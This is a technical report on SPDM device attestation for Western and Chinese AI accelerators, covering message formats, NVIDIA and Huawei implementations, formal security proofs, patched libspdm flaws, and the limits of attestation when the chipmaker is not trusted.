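The device returns its measurements in blocks. Each block starts with a one-byte index, which identifies the measurement on that device. The next three bytes give the measurement format and the size. In DMTF's format, another three bytes give the type and length of the value, and then the value itself follows. The types include:

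- code in read-only memory
- firmware that can change
- hardware configuration and firmware settings
- the firmware's version number and security version number
- the device's debug state

Suppose each accelerator reports its debug state and three hashes, one each for its main firmware, hardware configuration and firmware settings. Each block containing a hash is 55 bytes from the Western chip and 39 from the Chinese one. The debug block is 23 bytes from both because it contains no hash. The complete signed reply is 334 bytes from the Western chip and 254 from the Chinese one, again without any extra data.

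The debug block is the best example of a measurement that one verifier could judge the same way for both chips, because it always has index 254 and a fixed layout. It can show whether anyone has enabled invasive debugging on the chip, which may let them read its keys or change its firmware. Separate bits cover debugging that is active now, that has happened since the last restart, and that has happened at any time since the chip left manufacturing mode. A chip may not support all of these bits, so the verifier also has to check which ones the chip reports.

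The measurement signature covers the six messages in $A$ and every measurement request $Q$ and reply $R$, except for the signature itself:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(A \parallel Q_1 \parallel R_1 \parallel \dots \parallel Q_n \parallel R_n)$$

A verifier can fetch several measurements without signatures and request one signature at the end, which saves the chip some work. If any other kind of message comes in between, the final signature leaves out everything before that message. DMTF advises against using any measurement until the signature has passed verification. The signature also leaves out the certificate messages, so DMTF recommends completing a challenge first.

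SPDM also has a flag that shows whether a device recomputes its measurements on request or may return the ones from its last restart. If a chip returns only old measurements and the verifier requires new ones, someone has to restart the chip.

The table compares the two runs.

| Item | Western accelerator | Chinese accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Version request | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Capabilities request and reply | 20 bytes each | 20 bytes each |
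| Algorithms offered by the verifier | The same list | The same list |
| Algorithms chosen by the device | P-384, SHA-384 | SM2, SM3 |
| Hash of a certificate chain | 48 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Challenge | 44 bytes | 44 bytes |
| Nonce from each side | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Signature | 96 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Reply to the challenge | 238 bytes | 174 bytes |
| Request for signed measurements | 45 bytes | 45 bytes |
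| Block with one firmware hash | 55 bytes | 39 bytes |
| Block with the debug state | 23 bytes | 23 bytes |
| Signed measurements | 334 bytes | 254 bytes |

Every difference in the table comes from the choice of algorithms. A programmer could write one parser for both chips that takes the hash and signature lengths as settings.

### Secure sessions and post-quantum algorithms

After checking a device, the verifier or the server can open an encrypted session with it. The two sides exchange temporary public values and derive shared keys from them, and the device signs its part of the exchange to prove its identity. The Western accelerator could use P-384 for the key exchange and AES-256 for encryption, while the Chinese one could use SM2 and SM4. The verifier can also request measurements inside the session.

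The quantum-resistant methods in SPDM 1.4 are ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key exchange, all US federal standards. The signatures are much longer than those of P-384 or SM2, at 2,420 to 4,627 bytes for ML-DSA and 7,856 to 49,856 bytes for SLH-DSA. SPDM can split long messages into chunks for devices with little memory.

If both accelerators used ML-DSA, one of the new post-quantum algorithms in SPDM 1.4, one signature check would work for both. But version 1.4 has no Chinese post-quantum algorithm, and China may want its own, as it did with SM2. DMTF could add Chinese algorithms to a later version. Makers could also use SPDM's extension fields, which refer to algorithms in the registries of other bodies such as TCG, but a verifier would still need code for those algorithms.

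### What SPDM leaves to the maker

Successful SPDM runs would show the verifier that two chips hold certified keys and have signed certain measurements. Deciding whether to trust the chips would require four things that SPDM does not provide.

A device gives each measurement an index from 1 to 254. DMTF fixes the meaning of only two, 253 for a manifest and 254 for the debug state. It reserves 240 to 252 for future use and lets makers use 1 to 239 as they like, so the Western accelerator might report its main firmware at index 1 and the Chinese one at index 5. The type field would show that both are changeable firmware, but not that they do the same job.

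Makers can also divide their firmware differently. One accelerator might report a single hash for all its firmware, while another reports a separate hash for each internal processor. SPDM does not require a maker to measure every piece of firmware, so a chip could omit an important component from its measurements and still follow the specification. A generic verifier would not detect the omission, because it has no list of the components that should be measured.

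A device can describe its own measurements in a manifest, for example by stating which index belongs to which firmware component. SPDM allows a free-form manifest, whose layout is up to the maker, and a structured one, whose header identifies the organisation responsible for the layout. SPDM does not define the contents of either. A verifier that does not know the maker's layout can only confirm that the chip signed the manifest.

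Each maker has to publish its own reference values, calculated with the hash function that its chip uses. Security version numbers are easier to handle because they should be plain eight-byte integers, so a verifier can require a minimum number without storing a hash for each release. But each maker has its own numbering, so version 7 from one maker can't be compared with version 7 from another.

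The verifier could sometimes avoid the difference between SHA-384 and SM3 by asking for the raw data instead of a hash, then calculating whichever hash it needs. This would work for a short list of settings but usually not for firmware. A measurement block's two-byte size field limits it to 65,535 bytes of measurement data, and firmware is often much larger. A device can also withhold raw data that contains secrets.

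**Trust anchors.** The two certificate chains end at different roots, and SPDM leaves it to the verifier's operator whether to accept either.

Makers can also add their own messages to SPDM, which does not automatically define how a signature should cover them. If a maker put important evidence in such messages, a verifier would need the maker's documentation to request and check it.

SPDM would still save a lot of work, because a verifier could use the same code to connect to each chip, prevent replay and check signatures. It would mainly need a description of each product, which the makers or somebody else must write in a form that software can use.

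### Adding IETF tokens and manifests

Two IETF formats could supply part of what is missing. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) defines standard labels for evidence, and the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) defines a standard layout for reference values. SPDM would still carry the messages between the server and the accelerator.

The statements in an EAT are called claims. Standard claims include the nonce, the manufacturer, the hardware model and the debug state. A token can also have a separate section for each component of a machine. In the example, the server could produce one token with a section for each accelerator's measurements, certificates or both. A verifier could then find each chip's model and firmware under the same labels.

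The server would have to choose between two ways of filling in these sections:

- **Values only.** The server checks each SPDM signature itself and copies the measurements into the token. The token is short, and the distant verifier needs no code for SM2 if the server signs with a Western algorithm. But the verifier must trust the server to have checked and copied everything correctly.
- **The full exchange.** The server includes all the SPDM messages that each accelerator signed. The verifier can check both signatures itself, so it does not have to trust the server's account of the measurements. In return, it needs code for both families of algorithms and a trust anchor for each accelerator maker.

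For rival companies, the full exchange is therefore the better choice. Sending only the values would be reasonable if the server collected them in a protected environment that the verifier had already checked.

EAT has a weakness similar to SPDM's. Most of its claims are optional, and separate documents called profiles specify which ones a particular use requires. If a Western and a Chinese maker wrote different profiles, a verifier would again need code for each. To avoid this, the makers would have to agree on one profile, including a common way to name firmware components.

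CoRIM covers the reference values against which the verifier compares the measurements. An entry for the Western accelerator might give the SHA-384 value for index 1 in a certain firmware release, while an entry for the Chinese accelerator might give the SM3 value for index 5. The verifier could process both entries with the same program, without built-in knowledge of either numbering system. NVIDIA already combines the two standards for its network devices, using SPDM to collect measurements and a CoRIM-based method to share the reference values.

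A CoRIM entry can also contain several hashes of the same firmware, each labelled with its hash function. A Chinese maker could therefore publish SHA-384 and SM3 values together, as long as its customers' software recognised the SM3 label. This would be useful for a chip that can report in either, but it would not help a verifier without SM3 support, because the chip in the example still uses SM3 throughout the exchange.

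SPDM's structured manifest could connect the two layers. Its header can refer to the public registry for CBOR, the compact data format that CoRIM uses and EAT can use. A maker could therefore put a description in an IETF format at index 253, and the accelerator would sign it along with its other measurements. This is an inference from the two designs, and the makers would still have to agree on which IETF structure to use.

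These formats make information easier to read but do not require anyone to publish it. A maker can comply fully with SPDM and EAT while keeping its reference values secret, which leaves outsiders unable to judge its firmware. A maker can also publish a correct hash without explaining what the firmware does. CoRIM files also need a signature that the verifier trusts, so the verifier must again decide which trust anchors to accept.

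### A second certificate for the same chip

A foreign customer might not want to install a Chinese maker's root as a trust anchor. SPDM may offer an alternative, because a device can store up to eight certificate chains, in slots numbered 0 to 7. Slot 0 normally holds the maker's chain. DMTF allows others, such as the server's assembler or the customer's administrators, to fill the remaining slots.

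Suppose an independent laboratory wants to certify the Chinese accelerator in the example. It could proceed as follows:

1. The laboratory challenges the chip through slot 0 and checks the maker's certificate.
2. It sends GET_CSR. The chip returns a certificate signing request, which contains its public key and a signature made with the matching private key.
3. The laboratory examines the request and issues a certificate under its own root.
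4. It sends the new chain to the chip with SET_CERTIFICATE, and the chip stores it in slot 1.
5. A customer's verifier later asks the chip to use slot 1 and checks the chain against the laboratory's root.

The customer would then need the laboratory's root but not the maker's. Several laboratories could certify the same chip, and each customer could choose which one to rely on. DMTF recommends a certificate in slot 0 that effectively never expires, but it lets the issuer choose an end date for the other slots. So a laboratory could issue certificates for one year and renew them only after another inspection.

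The maker would have to build in the messages for requesting and installing certificates, which are optional, leave at least one slot open, and decide who may write to it. DMTF leaves this authorisation to others, although it requires a secure session when someone fills slots 1 to 7 outside a trusted environment. Poor authorisation would let a hostile operator delete the laboratory's certificate and so stop customers from using it, though the operator could not forge a replacement without the laboratory's key.

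The laboratory also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The signature on the request proves only that the sender has the private key, and a program on an ordinary computer could hold a key and sign the same kind of request. The laboratory could rely on the maker's certificate in slot 0, but its own certificate would then add little independent evidence that the key is in protected hardware. For a stronger guarantee, it would have to handle the chips in person, perhaps at the factory, and learn enough about the design to see how the chip protects its keys, which few chipmakers would willingly reveal.

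The new certificate would not change how the chip signs, so if the chip has only an SM2 key, a customer's verifier still needs SM2 code, even if the laboratory is in Europe. A chip with both an SM2 key and a P-384 key would be more useful. SPDM 1.4 lets the chip group its slots into banks, each with a different algorithm. The Chinese maker could certify the SM2 key for customers in China, and a foreign laboratory could certify the P-384 key for customers abroad.

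SPDM also has an optional feature that lets a chip generate a new key pair on request, which would make a second certificate more valuable. If the laboratory had a chip do this after it left the factory, a copy of the old key could not be used to forge evidence under the laboratory's certificate. A maker that had secretly weakened the chip's random number generator might still be able to predict the new key, so the laboratory would need to examine the generator's design too.

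The laboratory would also have to decide what its certificate covers. If the laboratory certified only the chip's identity, customers would still depend on the maker for reference values. It could also publish its own CoRIM file for firmware it had inspected. Customers could then check both the chip and its firmware without relying directly on the maker's signatures, but the laboratory would have to inspect every new firmware release.

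## Which accelerators use SPDM today

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs respond to SPDM requests, and public information explains how a customer checks the replies. There is no comparable evidence for Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei describes a root of trust and remote attestation for them but does not name the protocol that carries the attestation evidence. SPDM may reach Chinese data centres first through server management, because a Chinese open-source project has already approved an interface for querying components that support SPDM.

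### NVIDIA's GPUs

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of NVIDIA's attestation. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, studied the H100. They modified its GPU driver module, the only part of the system with open source code, to record what it did, and pieced together the rest from patents, talks and forum posts. They found that the driver in the customer's virtual machine sends SPDM requests and a small processor inside the GPU answers them.

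The H100 uses SPDM for encryption as well as evidence. The driver and the GPU open an SPDM session and agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys. Of these, 32 protect the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU, and the other 12 protect its management and security processors.

The driver requests signed measurements as evidence. According to a developer's outline on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, it does this through libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation of SPDM. The resulting report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.

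NVIDIA gives each GPU a permanent identity key in the factory. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which it derives partly from measurements taken at start-up and uses to sign its attestation report. The GPU supplies the lowest two of the five certificates in the chain, and the driver supplies the rest, including NVIDIA's root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root instead. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

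NVIDIA also publishes the reference values. The verifier uses the version information in the report to download one signed manifest for the driver and another for the VBIOS, then compares the measurements with the allowed values in those manifests. The forum post's title shows the limits of this process by asking what the "driver" values measured, even though the poster could follow every step of the check.

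A customer can run the verifier inside its own virtual machine or use NVIDIA's remote service. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the result includes, such as the driver and VBIOS versions and whether the measurements matched. The match result is called "measres", a standard name from the IETF's Entity Attestation Token, but many of the other names begin with "x-nvidia-gpu". Another maker's GPU would need different names for the same facts, or the makers would have to agree on new ones.

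To combine evidence from two makers, Intel's Trust Authority service works alongside NVIDIA's service, which checks the GPU against NVIDIA's reference values. Each maker therefore verifies its own hardware, even though they cooperate and both know SPDM well. A Chinese accelerator could fit into the same arrangement without using SPDM, as long as customers accepted a verifier run by its maker.

### Which NVIDIA products are covered

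NVIDIA's support for SPDM is fairly recent. A reply in the 2024 NVIDIA forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* describes SPDM on the older Ampere generation as a proof of concept. At that time, only the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, effectively supported SPDM.

NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* now cover confidential computing on the H100, H200, H20 and H800, all from the Hopper generation, and on the newer B200. NVIDIA made the H20 and H800 for the Chinese market to comply with US chip export limits. These two chips probably answer SPDM requests the same way the H100 does, although the release notes list only the firmware they need. If so, some accelerators in Chinese data centres can already produce SPDM evidence, using a certificate chain that leads to an American company's root.

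NVIDIA also uses SPDM in its network devices. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch, which connects GPUs to each other, along with three generations of ConnectX network cards and the BlueField-3 data processor. These devices can carry SPDM over MCTP, the server-management protocol. A separate root-of-trust chip, listed in NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, can also do this.

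The SPDM commands that NVIDIA lists for these devices let a verifier authenticate a device and read its signed measurements, but not open an encrypted session or install another certificate. An independent laboratory therefore could not use SPDM to add its own certificate, and customers have to rely on NVIDIA's. Customers can build their own verifiers for NVIDIA's network products, but NVIDIA remains both the endorser and the source of reference values.

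### Intel and AMD

DMTF publishes a list of companies that say they have adopted its standards. Companies apply to be listed, and DMTF does not check their claims. As of May 2026, Intel claimed SPDM adoption and AMD did not. No company from mainland China was on the list, but NVIDIA was not on it either, so a company's absence is almost no evidence that it hasn't adopted SPDM.

Intel makes its claim about the company as a whole, without naming a product. The claim might refer to processors or network cards, so it does not establish that Gaudi accelerators respond to SPDM requests. The status of AMD's Instinct accelerators is also unclear.

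Intel and AMD also make server processors that can run protected virtual machines, using features called TDX and SEV-SNP respectively. NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on one of these features. Like the Linux SPDM library, these processors are on the requesting side, so they do not show that Intel's or AMD's accelerators can reply.

### Attaching a device with TDISP

A protected virtual machine hides its memory from the rest of the server, including attached devices. To send data to an H100, software therefore encrypts it and copies it to unprotected memory, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts it. The extra copying and encryption take time.

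PCI-SIG designed the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) to let an approved device use the protected memory directly. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area in which the virtual machine runs. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. Trusted firmware on the server authenticates the device and opens a secure session with it, using SPDM.
2. The two sides use the session to set up keys for encrypting the PCI Express link.
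3. The firmware tells the device to lock the configuration of the function that the virtual machine wants to use. The device returns a nonce.
4. The virtual machine examines the device's certificates, its measurements and a report on the locked configuration, and decides whether to accept it.
5. If it accepts, the firmware sends a start command containing the nonce, and the device can begin working with protected data.

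If someone later changes a locked setting, the device puts the interface into an error state and stops handling protected data through it. This is a useful addition to ordinary attestation because the server's operator can reconfigure a device after it passes an SPDM check.

TDISP uses SPDM, so an accelerator with full TDISP support must be able to answer SPDM requests. Linux Plumbers Conference's *SPDM BoF* (2022) lists TDISP among the technologies that had adopted SPDM, along with PCI Express link encryption and Compute Express Link. A Chinese chipmaker that announced TDISP support would in effect be announcing SPDM support too.

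Gu and colleagues expected NVIDIA to introduce this kind of direct access with its Blackwell generation. NVIDIA has since described direct access using TDISP and link encryption in a white paper on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The server's processor and system software must also support the scheme.

Huawei's alternative to TDISP, Confidential Device Assignment (CoDA), works with devices that have no confidential-computing features. In its *Computing Infrastructure Security Technical White Paper*, Huawei (2025) argues that TDISP generally requires new chips or protocol stacks and that slow updates to bus standards have held back its adoption. With CoDA, a Kunpeng CPU controls which parts of memory each device can reach and lets only the protected virtual machine use the device. In Huawei's tests with storage drives, protected virtual machines were as fast as ordinary ones.

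CoDA is easier to deploy because the device does not have to authenticate itself or encrypt anything. But since the device need not provide any evidence, a remote customer could check the Kunpeng processor and still not know whether the accelerator behind it was genuine or ran approved firmware. A device that cannot decrypt must also receive its data unencrypted, so someone with physical access to the connection could probably read it. If Chinese data centres adopt CoDA widely, accelerator makers will have less reason to add SPDM.

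### Huawei Ascend

Huawei's white paper is the best public evidence about attestation in Ascend products. It describes a hardware root of trust in the Ascend processors and in the chips that manage their servers, with support for secure boot and TCG's DICE. An Ascend processor can produce a measurement report of its identity and security status, and remote attestation also covers the software running on it. Ascend servers also accept standard TPMs.

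Huawei has therefore brought at least one TCG technology into its accelerators, which Vlasceanu's biography did not mention.

DICE alone is not enough to tell which protocol Ascend uses, because it governs how a chip derives keys and certificates from its firmware, while SPDM governs how another party requests them. A chip with DICE already has much of what it would need to answer SPDM requests, so Huawei could probably add SPDM through firmware, using libspdm for the messages, though this is an inference from the two designs.

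Huawei may use a private protocol. Its platform for combining Kunpeng CPUs with Ascend accelerators uses what the company calls a "cross-device trust transfer protocol" and an extended security protocol on the bus between them. Huawei does not identify either as SPDM or TDISP in its description of the platform. Each could be a private design or a modified version of a shared one.

Huawei Cloud already has its own attestation protocol for protected environments on CPUs. It provides functions similar to a TPM's, but Huawei redefined the measurements and protocol for its cloud servers. Huawei plans to extend these environments to accelerators under the name xEnclave. Each accelerator would authenticate itself to a group of roots of trust, which would check its identity and measurements and store the results. Customers could then attest a whole cluster at once.

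This would be convenient, but a foreign customer might receive only Huawei Cloud's conclusion about each Ascend chip. The customer would need the chip's signed measurements to verify it independently, and it is unclear whether xEnclave would pass them on.

### The Ascend-CC prototype

Researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich have built a more fully documented system, described in *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024). They modified the firmware of an Ascend 910A so that it could run encrypted AI models on a server with an untrusted operator. Unlike NVIDIA's system, theirs does not need a protected virtual machine on the CPU.

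The chip derives further keys from its permanent root key and a measurement of its firmware. Huawei, as the chip's maker, signs the derived keys. The owner of the AI model and the owner of the data each perform an authenticated key exchange with the chip, so each shares a separate secret with it. Before decrypting anything, the chip cuts off the server's access to the relevant memory.

Dhar and colleagues also protect the order of the computation. An accelerator normally receives a list of tasks from the server, and a hostile operator could insert one that copies the secret model into the output. To prevent this, the model's owner computes an authentication code over the programs in order, and the data's owner computes another over the memory addresses where the server has placed those programs. The chip recalculates both codes and refuses to run the model if either doesn't match. SPDM's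 standard measurements cover firmware and settings, so they would not detect a change to this task list.

With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the protections slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 0.028% and a much smaller model by 0.91%. The researchers did not modify the hardware, so even a processor from Huawei's older 910A generation has the basic components for attestation.

Dhar and colleagues do not tie their key exchange to SPDM. An SPDM session also begins with a key exchange that the device signs, so SPDM could probably replace this step without changing the rest of the design. The trust anchor is a greater obstacle. The researchers assume that the cloud provider has a certificate system to confirm that the chip is genuine, although they otherwise treat the provider as a possible attacker. A commercial version would need a trust anchor that customers could obtain independently.

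It is unclear how much of *Ascend-CC* has gone into Huawei's products. The protected environment in the 2025 white paper also treats the server's software as untrusted, but relies on an additional component that isolates the accelerator's memory and connects it to a trusted bus. The prototype therefore shows what Ascend hardware can do with modified firmware, which may differ from what a customer can buy.

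### Server management and component makers

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer that monitors the machine even when its main processors are off. openUBMC is a Chinese open-source project that develops software for BMCs, and staff at companies including Kunlun Technology work on it.

The project has designed a way for the controller to authenticate components over SPDM when they power on. Its reviewers also approved eight additions to its Redfish interface that let an administrator list trusted components, read their certificates and request signed measurements. The administrator can choose a certificate slot and supply a nonce, which could come from a remote verifier.

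Both SPDM proposals had passed review by the end of November 2025. On 1 December, byosoft_fanghanxia (2025), an engineer at the firmware company Byosoft, reported in *【待评审】支持redfish标准TrustedComponent资源新增属性* that three related changes were finished. Those changes add information to the list of trusted components, but they do not show that the SPDM requests were working or that any server maker had shipped them.

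The interface follows DMTF's data model. *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023) proposes using the same model in OpenBMC, whose software runs on many Western servers. The same management program could therefore request SPDM evidence from Chinese and Western servers with few changes. This is the clearest current example of Chinese and Western developers adopting a shared attestation interface, although the interface works only if the components inside the servers can reply.

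openUBMC's *GPU Adaptation Guide for Specification 1.0* covers accelerators, with separate device classes for GPUs and for NPUs, the type of chip to which Ascend belongs. But Ascend cards can currently be difficult to identify. In *通过 BoardID 解决 Atlas 300ipro/vpro/v 系列加速卡无法识别正常区分问题*, a user describes three models of Huawei's Atlas 300 accelerator card that reported the same identification codes, so the controller could not tell them apart. The user wrote a software component to read a board number from each card, and believed that the cards' own management code was closed. An SPDM certificate could have identified the model if the cards had one and Huawei had filled in the recommended fields.

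SPDM could reach Chinese servers before any Chinese accelerator supports it, because companies such as xFusion, IEIT and H3C can use it to check imported network cards or GPUs. Montage and LeapIO also make products that suit SPDM, since the protocol has spread to Compute Express Link and to specifications for data-centre storage drives. These are reasons to expect SPDM from the five companies, but they do not show that any of them has adopted it.

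### UnifiedBus and Chinese standards

Huawei is also developing its own connection between chips, UnifiedBus, which it presents as a single technology that can replace PCI Express, Compute Express Link, NVIDIA's NVLink and several network protocols. According to Li's *Who defines AI interconnects next?*, Huawei introduced UnifiedBus 2.0 in September 2025 with a large AI system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, and promised to open UnifiedBus 2.0 to other companies. Version 2.0.1 followed in May 2026, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)*, which uses the Chinese name for UnifiedBus, Lingqu.

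PCI-SIG's security schemes apply to PCI Express, so an Ascend processor that connects mainly through UnifiedBus would not gain SPDM as a by-product of adopting TDISP. Device authentication may also be more important on such a connection. Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) describes machines in which many servers pool and share their memory. A chip with malicious firmware might reach data far beyond its own server unless the system checks each chip before admitting it.

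Huawei encrypts traffic in its AI clusters. Its security white paper describes a system called Unisec, which uses group keys and fast encryption for connections within and between these large machines. Group keys protect data only if they go to the right chips, so the system must first authenticate the devices in some way. SPDM could do this, because it can run over different kinds of connection, but somebody would have to define how UnifiedBus carries its messages. It is unclear whether Huawei has done so or has designed its own method. The UnifiedBus Base Specification is the most likely place to find the answer.

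China's national designs, the TCM and the TPCM, were made for computers and servers. A TPCM can check a server's first firmware before the main processor starts, but this does not give a remote customer signed evidence from an accelerator inside the server. It is unclear whether China has a national or industry standard for providing such evidence and, if so, whether that standard reuses SPDM.

### SPDM support by product

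In the table, "documented" means that technical documents or research describe SPDM support, and "announced" means that support is planned. A product marked "no evidence found" may still have unpublished support. One marked "not checked" may well have public documents that mention SPDM.

| Product or company | Attestation in public sources | SPDM status |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Signed report with 64 measurement records; NVIDIA supplies the root and reference values | Documented |
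| NVIDIA H200, H20, H800 and B200 | Confidential-computing mode | Likely, by comparison with the H100 |
| NVIDIA NVLink 6 switch, ConnectX-7 to ConnectX-9, BlueField-3 | Signed measurements, with reference values in CoRIM format | Documented, version 1.1 |
| Intel Gaudi | Intel claims SPDM as a company, without naming products | Not established |
| AMD Instinct | Not checked | Not checked |
| Huawei Ascend products | Root of trust, DICE and remote attestation; protocol not named | No evidence found |
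| Huawei *Ascend-CC* | Research prototype with an authenticated key exchange and checks on the task list | No evidence found |
| Huawei Cloud xEnclave | Announced; attestation of whole clusters, including accelerators | No evidence found |
| Huawei UnifiedBus | Encryption with group keys in Huawei's clusters | No evidence found; base specification not checked |
| openUBMC | Interface for requesting certificates and signed measurements | Documented as a design, for the requesting side only |
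| Hygon, Cambricon, Alibaba, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX accelerators | Not checked | Not checked |
| xFusion, IEIT, H3C, Montage and LeapIO | Not checked | Not checked |
| Chinese standards for accelerator attestation | Not checked | Not checked |

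## What a valid attestation proves when the maker is not trusted

Researchers have proved that SPDM protects evidence on its way from a chip to a verifier, as long as the maker is honest and the chip's private key stays secret. If the verifier does not trust the maker, a valid attestation proves only that someone holding a key the maker certified signed the message. Independent laboratories, public logs and outside sensors can make deception harder, but each is something else the verifier has to trust.

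### Formal analyses of SPDM

For its first few years, SPDM had almost no published security analysis beyond three pages on threats in a DMTF white paper. Cremers, Dax and Naska built the first formal models of the protocol in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*. They translated version 1.2.1 into rules for Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a protocol, proves that the model allows none, or runs out of time or memory. The attacker in the model can read, change, block or invent any message on the network, but cannot break the cryptography.

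Tamarin could not handle all of SPDM at once, so the researchers split it into four models. One covered attestation, in which a verifier authenticates a device and requests signed measurements. The others covered three ways of opening an encrypted session:

- with certificates that lead up to a root authority
- with public keys that the two sides already hold
- with a secret key that the two sides already share

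In the attestation model, Tamarin proved that a network attacker could not impersonate an honest device or alter its signed measurements. In the session models, it proved that the two sides could authenticate each other and that the attacker could not learn the secret used to derive their encryption keys. The measurement proof did not require an earlier challenge, although DMTF recommends one.

Separate models cannot reveal an attack that combines two modes. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, therefore put all the modes into one model with 71 rules, compared with 22 to 41 in each earlier model. They expected the combination to be secure, but Tamarin found a way for someone with no keys to pass as a device's trusted partner:

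1. The attacker opens a session in certificate mode. The device proves its identity but does not ask the attacker to do the same.
2. Both sides derive temporary keys from values they have just exchanged, so the attacker knows these keys.
3. The attacker sends the closing message of the shared-secret mode instead, protected with the temporary keys.
4. The device checks the message with the same temporary keys. The check succeeds, and the device wrongly concludes that the attacker knows the shared secret.

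The device made this mistake because it did not check which mode the session had started in. The researchers carried out the attack on libspdm and found the same flaw in a version written in Rust. DMTF rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10, and released a patch about two months after receiving the report. With the patch, a device records whether a session began with a shared secret and rejects a closing message from the wrong mode. The researchers then used Tamarin to prove the main security properties of the corrected protocol with all the modes together.

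The flaw let an attacker impersonate the party contacting the device, and the attacker might then have reached functions that the device reserves for a trusted controller. It would not have let a fake accelerator pass attestation, because a verifier that requested signed measurements would still have received genuine ones.

These proofs cover version 1.2 with the fix. They do not extend to later additions such as the post-quantum algorithms in version 1.4.

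### Flaws in the shared code

Cremers and colleagues found that the authentication flaw was in the SPDM specification, where versions 1.1 to 1.2.1 allowed the switch. According to *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the specification does not contain the flaw, which affects only devices that support both kinds of session and require mutual authentication. The researchers' account is more convincing because DMTF added the missing check to the specification as well as to the code. The database also lists libspdm versions before 2.3.1 as vulnerable, but the researchers' attack worked on 2.3.1, and the patch is in 2.3.2.

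A second flaw in libspdm concerned the exponent a device sends to state its time limit for cryptographic operations. libspdm stored this exponent without checking it. A value of 64 or more is too large for a 64-bit calculation and could make the program behave unpredictably. NVD's *CVE-2023-32690 Detail* (2023) lists a patch in version 2.3.3 and a workaround, which is to stop communicating with any device that sends such a value.

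The timeout flaw matters more when the maker is not trusted, because the device supplies the number that triggers it. Software that checks a suspect chip has to process whatever the chip sends, so a hostile maker might attack the verifier instead of trying to pass its checks. Running this software on an isolated machine would limit the damage.

DMTF had tested libspdm with random inputs, automated proofs about its code and deliberate attacks by Intel and NVIDIA engineers, among other methods, but still recorded two vulnerabilities. Checking code for programming errors can miss a mistake in the order of messages, and a proof about the messages does not reveal an unchecked number in the code.

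NVIDIA has also used stricter programming tools. *NVIDIA* (2023), a paper from AdaCore, which supplies the tools, describes a library for part of SPDM 1.1. The library is written in SPARK, a language designed to let programmers prove that their code is free of certain errors. Such proofs could be especially useful for verifiers that must read evidence from rival makers.

If Chinese and Western accelerators both used libspdm, they would share its flaws and its patches, and researchers in China and the West would have a reason to examine the same code.

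### What the proofs leave out

The researchers' central result about measurements has a condition. In simplified form, with $pk$ for a public key and $m$ for a set of measurements, it is

$$\text{accepted}(pk, m) \land \text{honest}(pk) \Rightarrow \text{sent}(pk, m)$$

If a verifier accepts $m$ under the key $pk$, and an honest device created that key and keeps the private half secret, then that device sent $m$. The models include an attacker who gets the root authority to certify a false key for a device, but the guarantee does not apply to such a key because $\text{honest}(pk)$ is false.

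The result also does not establish that $m$ is true. In the Tamarin model, a measurement is just data that a device sends, so a chip that always reported the hash of approved firmware would satisfy the formula, whatever firmware it was running.

The models assume that signatures and hashes are unbreakable, so the results apply equally to a Chinese chip that uses SM2 and a Western one that uses P-384. They are not evidence that either algorithm is secure. The researchers also left out commands that makers define themselves, and warned that a badly designed one could undo most of the protocol's guarantees.

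Cremers and colleagues point out that SPDM authenticates keys, not devices. Only the maker's certificate connects a key to a particular piece of hardware. Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key and forge evidence without the maker's help.

### How a dishonest maker could pass every check

A verifier checks the certificate chain, the signature, the nonce and the measurements. A dishonest maker could pass all four checks in several ways:

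- **Fake devices.** The maker creates a key on an ordinary computer and certifies it as belonging to an accelerator. The computer can then answer every challenge, although no accelerator exists.
- **Copied keys.** The maker keeps a copy of a real chip's private key. It can sign a new nonce as easily as the chip can, so the nonce offers no protection.
- **Misleading firmware.** The maker puts a hidden function in its firmware and publishes the firmware's hash as a reference value. The chip truthfully reports this hash, and the verifier finds that it matches.
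- **False measurements.** The maker builds a root of trust that reports approved values while the chip runs something else.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) raise the case of a maker that colludes with an intelligence agency to issue valid attestations. A government that can compel the maker could get the same results.

A common format would let one verifier read evidence from both NVIDIA and Huawei, but the keys, certificates and reference values would still come from each chip's maker. If Huawei copied a chip's key, it could forge SPDM evidence as easily as evidence in a private Huawei format.

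Attestation from a distrusted maker's chip is still useful against other parties. A customer who rents accelerators may worry mainly about the data centre's staff, who cannot normally sign with the chip's key or get the maker to certify a false key. Valid evidence protects this customer if the maker has no reason to help the staff, but it gives very little protection if the data centre belongs to the maker or to a government that can give the maker orders.

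A signature also leaves a record. If an inspector later found that a chip had been running different firmware from what it reported, the signed evidence would show that a false statement had been signed with a certified key. The maker could claim that the key was stolen, but it would have to explain the theft to its other customers.

### An American verifier and a Chinese one

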